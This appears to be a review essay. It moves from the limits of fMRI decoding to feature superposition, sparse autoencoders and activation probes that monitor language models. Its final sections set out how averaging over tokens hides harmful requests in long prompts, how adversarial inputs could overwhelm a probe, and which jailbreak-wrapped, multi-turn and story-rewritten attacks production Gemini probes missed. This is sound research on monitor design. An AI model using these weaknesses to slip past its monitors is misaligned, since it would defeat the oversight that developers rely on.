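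Dubois tried repetition suppression on the two scanned monkeys, using blocks of faces in which the identity, the angle, both or neither changed. Neither change consistently increased the response. Ordinary decoding had already detected angle in the same animals, so this result is very weak evidence about identity. Dubois thought that the experiment had too little data and should have controlled the monkeys' attention, which strongly affects fMRI responses. A monkey that paid less attention to a repeated face would show a weaker response whatever its neurons were tuned to.

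### How averaging distorts similarity

Besides testing whether two stimuli can be told apart, many researchers ask which stimuli produce similar responses in a region. In representational similarity analysis, they measure the distance between the response patterns for every pair of stimuli, then compare the resulting table with one from a model. Averaging can distort this comparison because it shrinks some distances much more than others. The comparison would still work if every distance shrank by the same proportion.

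Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, constructed a worst case from eight discs. Each disc has a horizontal or vertical bar in its left half, its right half or both. Suppose that V1 has a separate group of neurons for each orientation in each half, and that a group responds with 1 unit to its own bar and 0 to anything else. One voxel adds up the two groups for the left half, and another adds up the two for the right. The squared distances between patterns are then:

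| Pair of discs | Neurons | Voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Two horizontal bars and two vertical bars | 4 | 0 |
| A horizontal bar on the left and one on the right | 2 | 2 |
| Two horizontal bars and one horizontal bar | 1 | 1 |

The discs that produce the most different responses in the neurons produce identical responses in the voxels. Real voxels probably keep a little orientation information, so the distance between these discs would not fall to zero, but the order of the distances could still reverse. For this set of discs, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen expected the table of distances from voxels to correlate negatively with the table from neurons.

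This happens because voxels average the activity of neighbouring neurons. If each voxel instead took a random mixture of neurons from the whole region, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the distances would stay almost unchanged. The number of voxels needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggested that this might explain why tables from fMRI and from single neurons sometimes look surprisingly similar. In V1, however, neighbouring neurons respond to the same position in the visual field but prefer different orientations, so averaging preserves information about position and weakens information about orientation.

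They addressed this by including the measurement process in the model. They tested the approach on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, treating each of its five convolutional layers as a brain region. Within each layer, they averaged units over neighbouring image positions and mixed different kinds of units with random positive weights. This gave 500 simulated voxels for each of 12 simulated people, and the voxels' responses to 92 photographs served as data. They then tried to identify which layer had produced each data set.

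An analysis that compared the voxels directly with the original units identified only layers 1 and 3 correctly. It attributed the data from layers 2, 4 and 5 to layer 3, with a probability close to 1 each time. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen then simulated voxels from every candidate layer, using 20 averaging widths because a real experimenter would not know the true one. They calculated how well each combination of layer and width predicted the observed distances, and averaged the results over the widths. This identified the correct layer in 58 of 60 data sets, and for all five layers when they combined the data from the 12 simulated people.

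The confident wrong answers are a useful warning because nothing in the output indicated a problem. But the remedy was tested under favorable conditions, since one of the five candidate models was always correct and the simulated voxels followed the same rules as the analysis. Real blood vessels might not follow those rules, and a brain region might match none of the models.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) extended this approach in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, with methods that let a model include an adjustable width for the averaging. They test each model on people and stimuli not used to fit it, to keep flexible models from winning just because they have more to adjust. They checked the methods on simulations, human fMRI and recordings from mice. Carlin and Kriegeskorte, in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, added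 a different constraint by requiring models to predict a region's average response to each face as well as the distances between faces.

### Functional smoothness

Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, argued that because fMRI loses so much detail, its successes should rule out some ideas about how the brain stores information. If two stimuli produce different activity inside a voxel but the same total, the voxel cannot distinguish them, just as 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both equal 8. Likewise, a signal that adds up several seconds of activity cannot distinguish a neuron that fires in bursts from one that fires steadily if both produce the same number of impulses. Whatever fMRI detects must therefore vary fairly gradually across the cortex and over time.

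Guest and Love then described a requirement that even a scanner with perfect resolution would face. They called a code functionally smooth if similar stimuli produce similar patterns. If x₁ and x₂ are two stimuli, and y₁ and y₂ are the patterns they produce, the code is functionally smooth when

sim(x₁, x₂) ∝ sim(y₁, y₂)

where sim is a measure of similarity such as a correlation. This does not require neighbouring voxels to respond alike. The patterns can look completely disordered, provided that similar stimuli produce similarly disordered patterns.

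A factorial code fails this test. Suppose that a stimulus has three properties, a, b and c, each equal to +1 or −1. The code stores eight numbers, namely 1, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc. Multiplying the codes for two stimuli entry by entry and adding up the products gives

(1 + a₁a₂)(1 + b₁b₂)(1 + c₁c₂)

This equals 8 if the stimuli are identical. If they differ in any property, the bracket for that property is zero, and so is the whole product. Two stimuli that share two properties are therefore no more alike in this code than two that share none. Hash functions, which computers use to turn data into short, arbitrary-looking labels, have a similar effect, because changing a single character produces an unrelated label. With either code, a robin would look no more like a sparrow than like a car. Brain scans do show such similarities, so Guest and Love concluded that the brain can't rely on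 these codes alone.

Some decoders could still work on codes like these. In the factorial code, property a has its own entry, so a decoder trained on all eight stimuli could read property a from new scans of them. It would fail on a new stimulus, because the usual linear decoders build their weights from the training patterns, and a new pattern in this code has nothing in common with any of them. Decoding new scans of familiar stimuli is therefore weak evidence of a smooth code, while decoding unfamiliar stimuli is much stronger evidence.

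The argument also has a selection effect. fMRI succeeds where the code happens to be smooth, so its successes are little evidence about the rest of the code. Guest and Love accepted that the brain might also use precise timing.

### Scanning artificial networks

To find out which codes are smooth, Guest and Love "scanned" artificial neural networks, comparing the patterns that different inputs produced. They began with untrained networks that had random weights and up to eight layers of 100 units each. The inputs were a random list of 100 numbers and 19 increasingly noisy versions of it. Functional smoothness, measured as the correlation between input similarities and output similarities, was 0.86 after one layer and 0.22 after eight.

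They suggested that this decline was a basic geometric property of networks with many layers. It depends heavily on the size of the weights. Each unit added up 100 inputs using weights with a standard deviation of 1, so its total was typically about 10 units above or below zero. It then passed the total through a function, tanh, that turns anything beyond about ±2 into almost exactly +1 or −1. Units like these nearly behave as switches, and for switches, two inputs with a correlation of ρ produce outputs with a correlation of about

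(2/π) arcsin ρ

When two inputs start with a correlation of 0.99, their correlation falls to 0.91 after one layer, 0.73 after two, 0.35 after four and 0.06 after eight. If the weights were a tenth as large, the weighted sums would mostly stay in the range where tanh is nearly linear, and the correlation would still be above 0.98 after eight layers.

Guest and Love also examined Inception-v3, a trained image classifier with 26 layers, using 40 photographs of banjos, guitars, mopeds, sports cars, lions, tigers, robins and partridges. In a middle layer, related categories produced similar patterns, and the patterns for lions were more like those for robins than those for guitars. In a later layer, photographs of the same category still produced similar patterns, but most of the similarity between categories had disappeared, and the patterns for mopeds were no more like those for sports cars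 than those for robins. Guest and Love predicted that if the brain's visual areas worked the same way, fMRI would reveal less about similarity in the later areas.

Each unit in these scans served as a voxel, so the scans show the networks' codes without the averaging that misled the analysis of AlexNet. Later research supports part of the result for trained networks. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that when a classifier keeps training after it stops making errors on its training images, the patterns in its last layer converge on a single point for each category, with all the points equally far apart. At that stage, the pattern for a tiger is no closer to the pattern for a lion than to the pattern for a banjo. But this results from training a network to separate labels, so it may not apply to a brain, which learns mostly without them. Guest and Love had wanted to compare networks trained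 without labels, but none was accurate enough at the time. Accurate ones now exist, and in 2022 Konkle and Alvarez reported that they matched responses in human visual cortex about as well as networks trained with labels. Late layers may also retain more than the category, since Karami and colleagues reported in 2026 that orientation coding re-emerges in deep networks.

### Decodable information and used information

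The face patches show that neurons can carry information fMRI does not reveal. De-Wit and colleagues had raised the opposite problem, that a decoder may find information the brain never uses. For this reason, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein rejected what they called the "decoder's dictum", the common assumption that decoding something from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it.

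*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) defines a pattern of activity as a representation of something if the pattern's function is to carry information about that thing to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Decoding alone cannot establish that other regions use the information.

Defenders of decoding can reply that a linear decoder only computes a weighted sum, as a single neuron roughly can. If the decoder succeeds, a neuron with enough of the right connections could extract the same information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept this, and note that linear decoders are therefore informative about the format of the code as well as its content. But this shows only that the brain could use the information if such connections exist.

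They also explained that a decoder's name can easily exaggerate what it does. Suppose a "cat versus dog" decoder distinguishes scans of a person looking at one photograph of each animal. It would probably succeed with activity from the retina too, because any two different photographs produce different activity there. Adding more photographs does not solve this if the same ones appear in training and testing, since a decoder with many weights can learn each photograph separately. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test the decoder on animals that were not in the training data. Even then, the decoder might be using a visual feature, such as the shape of the ears.

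A decoder's weights also don't reliably show where the information is. The best decoder may give a large weight to a voxel that holds no information about the stimulus, in order to subtract noise it shares with an informative voxel. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds that the boundary a classifier learns varies from run to run, and concludes that the method doesn't reliably show what information the brain uses or where it is.

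One response came from Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, who thought that decoding would be better evidence of representation if its results also predicted behaviour. For example, people should answer more slowly and make more mistakes when the pattern of brain activity is closer to the decoder's boundary between "cat" and "dog". Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly argued that a decoder that predicts errors and reaction times on individual trials can serve as a rough model of how the brain reaches its decisions, but they said such studies were rare.

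This is a more demanding test, and a decoder that depends on a detail irrelevant to the person's decision should usually fail it. But it still relies on correlation. A blurred photograph would slow people down and weaken the patterns throughout the visual system, including in regions that contribute nothing to the answer. An experimenter could rule that out only by directly changing the activity in one region.

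## 2022 to 2026: recovering features that are mixed across neurons

A language model's hidden state, unlike a voxel's signal, is not an average imposed by the measurement. It is still a mixture, because the network itself combines many features in the same numbers. Researchers usually describe the mixing as

h = Wf

Here h is a hidden state of d numbers, called neurons or dimensions (this d is unrelated to d′). The list f gives the strengths of m features, and most of these strengths are zero for any one token. Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents one feature, so h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

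A voxel adds up the activity of neighbouring neurons, so the information it preserves depends on how the neurons are laid out. The neurons of a hidden state have no spatial layout. Neuron 17 is no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 3,000, and nothing makes neighbours in the list respond alike. The mixing of features across these neurons is more like the hypothetical case that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen considered, where every voxel takes a random mixture of neurons from the whole region.

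There is some direct evidence that networks add features together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The hidden state for the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. Ten further examples gave the same result, but the raw pixels did not add up in this way.

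### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition by training small networks on artificial data with sparse features, meaning each was zero most of the time. Sparsity let the networks store more features than they had dimensions, but the features interfered with one another, and a non-linear step had to filter out the interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features and two neurons. The three feature directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the overlap between any two of them, measured by their dot product, is −0.5. The simplest linear readout estimates each feature's strength as the dot product of its direction with h.

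| True strengths | Linear readout |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.85, −0.2, −0.65 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout gets its strength right but also returns −0.5 for each absent feature. If strengths cannot be negative, replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU) removes these errors. When two features are equally active, the output after ReLU identifies the right two but shows them at half their strengths. When one is much weaker than the other, as in the third row, the output for the weaker one is zero.

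A better decoder can recover the third row exactly if it can assume that at most two features are active. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and any h between w₁ and w₂ must have come from features 1 and 2. That leaves two equations with two unknowns, which for the third row give 1 and 0.3. This decoder is non-linear because the equations it solves depend on where h falls. No decoder can recover the last row, since three equally active features produce the same hidden state as no active features.

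A probe that estimates a feature's strength badly because of interference may still detect the feature well. Shi and colleagues also consider two features that share one neuron in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however small p is. With a ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05. But a monitor that only has to rank texts by feature 1 can use h itself, and its AUROC would be about 0.98 at the same p.

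### How many neurons a decoder needs

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a long list of numbers can be recovered from a shorter list of sums. If at most k of the m features are active and W is suitably random, then a number of neurons of order

k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every possible combination exactly. The decoder has to know W. Among all the lists f that satisfy Wf = h, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest total.

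In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to a million features with 100 active at once. Ignoring constants, it gives about 920 neurons. In their simulations, recovery became reliable at about twice the formula's value, or 1,840 here. A typical hidden state of 4,096 numbers would be large enough either way.

A linear probe has a harder task. If its direction is b, its output is

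b · h = f₁(b · w₁) + f₂(b · w₂) + … + fₘ(b · wₘ)

One of these terms is the signal, and the rest are interference. If 100 other features are active and each overlaps with the probe by 0.01 with the same sign, the interference adds up to 1, as much as the signal from a fully active feature. Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε for every combination of k features. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

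Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that this growth is almost unavoidable. For a fixed error tolerance, order k² log m neurons are sufficient, and at least order

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

are necessary, whatever directions the network and the probes use. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe hardly helps, because a function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two scores. The result also has an encouraging side. For a fixed k, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

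For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the linear requirement at about 20,000 neurons, far more than 4,096. That figure is rough because it sets an unknown constant to 1, and because Garg and colleagues proved their main lower bound only for error tolerances above √5 k^1.5/√m. In this example, that threshold is about 2.2, which is larger than any feature's strength, since strengths range from −1 to 1. Their bound for classifying features as present or absent requires only k < √m, which the example satisfies.

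### Typical inputs and worst cases

The k² requirement comes from demanding that the probes work on every combination of features, including the least favourable. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked what is enough for a typical combination. If the feature directions are random and independent of which features are active, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The total interference then grows with √k instead of k. Without other noise, all m readouts are accurate to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

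d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

Vompa's formula requires on the order of k log m neurons, where m is the number of features and k is the number active. For a million features with 100 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, it gives about 15,300 neurons. At the same settings, the random construction that Garg and colleagues used for their upper bound would need about 2.6 million, which is more than one neuron per feature. With the other settings unchanged, 4,096 neurons would be enough for up to 26 active features under Vompa's formula.

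A monitor usually needs to detect only one feature, which is much easier than recovering a million. With 4,096 neurons and 100 active features of strength 1 in random directions, a probe for one feature typically overlaps with each of the others by 1/64, or about 0.016. These overlaps have random signs, so 100 of them add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The probe's output averages 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so d′ is 6.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate is about 1 in 1,450.

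The same false-alarm rate is too high for listing every active feature. Among a million candidates, about 690 absent features would cross the threshold, compared with 100 that were present. Weak features are also hard to detect. If the monitored feature has a strength of 0.1, d′ falls to 0.64 and the AUROC to 0.67.

The worst case is still much worse than the typical one. If the 100 active features were those with the largest positive overlaps with the probe, the interference would be about six times the signal from the feature itself. Random inputs would almost never cause this much interference, but someone trying to fool a monitor might search for an input that did.

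These calculations assume that the network's directions are random, which Vompa acknowledges is not guaranteed in real language models. They also assume a good probe, and a probe trained on too few examples could do much worse.

### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent, and networks can use this. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words similar directions. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so the presence of one helped the network reconstruct the other. A linear readout can also benefit from this kind of interference. If 10,000 features varied in only 1,000 independent ways, 1,000 neurons could hold them all, and a linear readout could recover each one exactly.

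The strength of this effect depended on the network's size and training. Words formed clear clusters of related meanings when the network had 200 neurons. The clusters faded with 800 neurons but returned when training penalised large weights. The months of the year formed a circle, a pattern researchers had already found in language models.

A probe may partly measure other features that usually occur with the one it is meant to detect. A "Christmas" probe that partly relies on "December" could be accurate on ordinary texts but fail on one about Christmas in July, an example Vompa uses.

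Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure using artificial features with known values. They withheld certain combinations from training. For example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. With up to 500 features, a linear probe for one feature was about 83 per cent accurate on the withheld combinations. A non-linear decoder that had to learn the directions from the data reached 92 per cent, and one that knew the true directions reached about 97 per cent. No public language benchmark withholds combinations in this way, so they could not repeat the test on a real language model.

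### Sparse autoencoders

All of these recovery results require the feature directions, or examples labelled with the feature of interest. In a trained language model, nobody knows the full set of features. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions from hidden states alone, without labels. It first computes a long list of activations z from a hidden state, then uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

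z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are adjustable. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most of the activations at zero, for example by minimising

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where λ sets the penalty for using many activations. A common alternative, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Each column of D is one entry in a learned dictionary of directions. Researchers decide what an entry stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

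Sparsity is essential because many different dictionaries can reproduce the same hidden states. A matching change to the strengths in f can offset any change to the directions in W. Requiring that only a few entries of f be active rules out most of these dictionaries, though not necessarily all.

The autoencoder computes its activations from h in a single step, with one weighted sum for each entry, so Garg and colleagues' result on ReLU applies to them. Other decoders work in several steps. In the third row of the three-feature example, where the strengths were 1, 0.3 and 0, a single step with ReLU gives 0.85, 0 and 0. Subtracting 0.85w₁ from h and applying the same weighted sums to the remainder gives 0.225 for feature 2, which the first step missed. Repeating this brings the estimates steadily closer to 1 and 0.3.

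Vompa built a sparse autoencoder that refines its activations in this way, and compared it with a one-step version and with matching pursuit, which picks out one entry at a time. On CLIP, an image network, the one-step version explained 70 per cent of the variance and the other two explained 76 per cent. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three explained about 99.9 per cent, probably because a few very large numbers dominate its hidden states. A more informative test replaced the hidden states with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Here the extra steps helped only with matching pursuit. The prediction loss, originally 1.98, rose by 0.10 with one step, 0.13 with 16 refinement steps and 0.04 with matching pursuit.

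Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a more basic problem: the learned directions were often wrong. When they kept the dictionary from a trained sparse autoencoder but replaced its one-step reading with a thorough search for the best activations, recovery hardly improved. Given the true directions, the same search recovered the features almost perfectly, even with 10,000 of them. An older dictionary-learning method worked well for 100 features after about 1,000 training examples, but at 5,000 features its directions were also mostly wrong. Vompa attributes the failures partly to one-step reading. The two findings are compatible because Vompa used the extra steps during training, when they could improve the dictionary as well as the activations.

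In real language models, researchers have to judge the dictionary indirectly. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues restricted sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet these scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features. It also doesn't show how useful the features are to a monitor. On ordinary text classification with Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classifiers using sparse autoencoder activations were about one percentage point less accurate than a probe on the whole hidden state.

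Sparse codes can be easier for people to interpret without being better at prediction. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, who converted lists of numbers representing words into sparse codes. The score on a test of how easily people could interpret each dimension rose from 46 to 92 per cent, but the sparse codes predicted brain scans no better than the original lists did.

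### Comparing networks that mix features differently

Two networks can represent the same features with different directions, for example because they started training from different random weights. Most similarity measures then underestimate how similar the networks' features are.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect for representational similarity analysis, the comparison of distances between response patterns described earlier. If networks A and B mix the same independent features with matrices W_A and W_B, the similarity score depends only on G_A = W_AᵀW_A and G_B = W_BᵀW_B, the tables of overlaps between feature directions:

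similarity ≈ tr(G_A G_B) / √[tr(G_A²) tr(G_B²)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For random and unrelated mixing, this is about d/(d + m). Two networks with 1,000 neurons each and the same 10,000 features would score only 0.09. The usual linear version of another popular measure, centred kernel alignment, gives the same result.

The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. By the same reasoning, two networks that each have 5,000 neurons and share only half of their 10,000 features would score about 0.17, nearly twice the score of the smaller networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

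The score can fall even though random mixing hardly changes distances, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies, because the original distances may be almost equal. Mixing into 1,000 neurons typically changes a squared distance by about 4.5 per cent. But if 10,000 independent features have strengths that follow a bell curve, the squared distances between unrelated inputs differ by only about 1.4 per cent, so the distortion is much larger than the differences. If the inputs fall into clearly separate groups, their distances would differ more, and the score should fall less. Liu and colleagues assumed independent features but acknowledged that real ones are correlated.

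Mixing also affects comparisons that match individual neurons between networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, showed that if each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best match has a correlation of only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different starting points. When they compared neurons by how they mixed these features, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

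Sparse autoencoders restored much of the lost similarity in these small networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but lowered it in those with only 8, possibly because networks that small had room for few of the same features. In larger image networks, the autoencoders improved the match between two copies of a vision transformer at both layers tested. For ResNet50, they improved it at a deep layer but worsened it at an intermediate one.

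In simulations where the true features were known, Liu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered most of the similarity if there were enough neurons for compressed sensing to work. They then compared two pretrained image networks, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one network's sparse activations predicted the other network's hidden states better than the first network's raw hidden states did. This result is weaker evidence than the simulations, because they had trained the two autoencoders together, partly to predict each network's hidden states from the other's sparse activations.

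Longon and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare networks with brains. They predicted the responses of voxels in higher visual areas, using the same collection of 7-tesla scans in which Roth and colleagues had found a coarse orientation map. Linear regression from sparse activations can give each feature its own weight, even when the network has mixed features in ways that regression from its neurons can't separate. In the one person they reported in detail, using sparse activations improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer, with similar results in three other people. The autoencoders had learned only from the networks' activity, so they could not have fitted the brain data in advance.

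Longon and colleagues accept that the autoencoders might have created useful new combinations instead of separating the networks' own features. They also had too little voxel data to train a reliable autoencoder on it, so they did not separate any features in the brain. Better voxel predictions therefore do not show that the brain's neurons hold features in superposition, and whether they do remains uncertain. Each voxel also averages across neighbouring neurons, which would add to any mixing within the neurons themselves.

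## 2025 to 2026: monitors that average over tokens

Superposition mixes features within a single hidden state. A monitor that reads a whole text usually also mixes information across tokens, by pooling many of them into one score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a request for help with a cyberattack might occupy a few dozen of them. Whether a probe detects the request depends heavily on how it pools the tokens.

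### Pooling rules

Suppose that a text has n tokens, whose hidden states at one layer are h₁ to hₙ. A linear probe with weights w and constant b gives each token a score:

sₜ = w · hₜ + b

The common pooling rules turn these scores into one number in different ways.

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
| Last token | sₙ |
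| Rolling window | the largest mean of any T neighbouring scores |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ |

The attention weights come from a second learned vector, q:

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / [exp(q · h₁) + … + exp(q · hₙ)]

The weights always add up to 1. The vector w determines what each token contributes, and q determines how much weight that contribution gets. A softmax probe is a simpler version that sets the weights from the scores themselves, so tokens with high scores count more.

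With mean pooling and a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the designer averages the hidden states or the scores:

w · [(h₁ + … + hₙ) / n] + b = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

The result depends only on the total of the token scores, so a text with one token that scores 100 and 99 that score 0 gets the same result as a text with 100 tokens that each score 1. If two texts have the same average hidden state, no choice of weights or threshold will separate them.

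### One strong token or many weak ones

Suppose that every token's score contains independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of σ, and that an attack raises the score of just one token, by 8σ. Averaging shrinks this signal to 8σ/n, but it shrinks the noise only to σ/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio, or d′, is therefore

8 / √n

This is 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.008 for a million. The AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.502, which is almost pure guesswork.

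Length has much less effect on the maximum. The largest of n noise values averages about 2.5σ for 100 tokens and 4.9σ for a million, slightly below the approximation σ√(2 ln n), so a token at 8σ stands out in either text.

The mean works better than the maximum, however, when the evidence is weak but widespread. Suppose a harmful text raises each of its 10,000 tokens by only 0.1σ. The mean also rises by 0.1σ, and its noise is just 0.01σ, so d′ is 10 and detection is nearly perfect. Decoders gained in a similar way when they combined the small biases of unevenly sampled voxels. The maximum also rises by 0.1σ, from about 3.85σ to 3.95σ, but it varies by about 0.3σ from one text to the next, so its d′ is only about 0.3.

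Rolling windows work well when the evidence is longer than one token but much shorter than the text. For example, if a text of a million tokens contains a ten-token phrase with each token raised by 3σ, the mean over the whole text has a d′ of only 0.03. The highest token in the phrase typically reaches about 4.5σ, which is lower than the largest noise value elsewhere in the text. But a ten-token window over the phrase averages 3σ, while the highest window of pure noise reaches only about 1.5σ.

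An attention probe can behave like the maximum on a short text and like the mean on a long one. Suppose that q · h is 7 units higher for the attack token than for every other token. The attack token's weight is then

e⁷ / (e⁷ + n − 1)

or 92 per cent among 100 tokens, but only 0.1 per cent among a million.

The maximum also depends on text length, but a designer can correct for this by raising the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 4σ, noise alone would trigger an alarm on about one in 300 texts of 100 tokens. A million-token text would contain about 32 noise values above that threshold, so almost every such text would trigger an alarm. A threshold of 6.5σ would nearly eliminate these false alarms and still catch the 8σ token 93 per cent of the time. No threshold would separate the mean's two sets of scores, because they overlap almost completely.

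These calculations treat the tokens as independent, but each token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it. A dangerous request early in a text may therefore also raise the scores of later tokens, making the first case more like the second. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives an example of how much information a late token can carry. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answer would turn out to be correct. Probes that read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as their preferred probe, which read late in the response. But information carried forward is compressed and filtered, and they expected pooling to recover signals that no single position retains.

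### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind ran into the problem of length while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on hidden states from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. To test the probes on long prompts, they combined requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

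They also set each probe's alarm threshold using only short prompts, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
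| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence about pooling. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe in the same way for the mean and the moving average, and changed only how they combined its scores at test time. For the moving average, they replaced each score with half of itself plus half of the previous running average, then took the highest value in the text. This reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13 to 1.73 per cent. The hidden states therefore contained the information in a form that a probe trained on short prompts could detect, but averaging over the whole prompt had obscured it.

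The probes in the other rows differ from the mean probe in more than pooling, because they first pass each hidden state through a small neural network. The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On a separate collection of datasets, the team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a standard linear method in earlier research, which Kramár and colleagues attributed to training settings chosen for larger probes. Poor training could explain some of the mean probe's misses on short attacks (13.69 per cent), but not the jump to 99.13 per cent.

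The attention probe missed many attacks but raised no false alarms, as we would expect if its weights were diluted. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, which is the opposite of what they found. When they also trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.34 per cent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.17 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The design can therefore handle long prompts if the training data includes them.

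The maximum probes had the opposite problem. Each probe has several "heads" (separate sets of weights) and adds up the highest score from each. These maxima tend to rise with the length of the text, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. More heads should make the mismatch worse, and the version with 20 heads did raise far more false alarms. However, results for these probes also varied widely between training runs. The error rates do not show how well the probes would have done with a threshold set on long prompts.

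Kramár and colleagues selected the last probe in the table for further tests. It uses attention to average the scores within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. On long prompts it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on such prompts. But it missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story.

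Dilution also occurs in inputs shorter than a million tokens. The mean probe missed 70 per cent of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, which are additions or changes to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards. The moving-average probe missed 3 per cent, but it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8 per cent for the mean probe.

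### Evidence spread through the text

The mean does much better when most of a text contributes to the answer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling rules for detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as ones about medical treatment. They trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other datasets, using hidden states from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B.

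Attention, softmax and the mean gave the best results, with attention only slightly ahead of the mean. The last token did badly throughout. The maximum and a rolling window of 40 tokens did well only on a small set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough. McKenzie and colleagues explained that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and only the three best rules use them all. The mean was also the strongest rule when training examples were scarce; an attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each token as well as which features to detect.

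An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and it can give too much weight to the wrong ones. In one example, the word "jammer" received a high score for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Ordinary text could also dilute the probe's score, which fell when a request for instructions on harassing people came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

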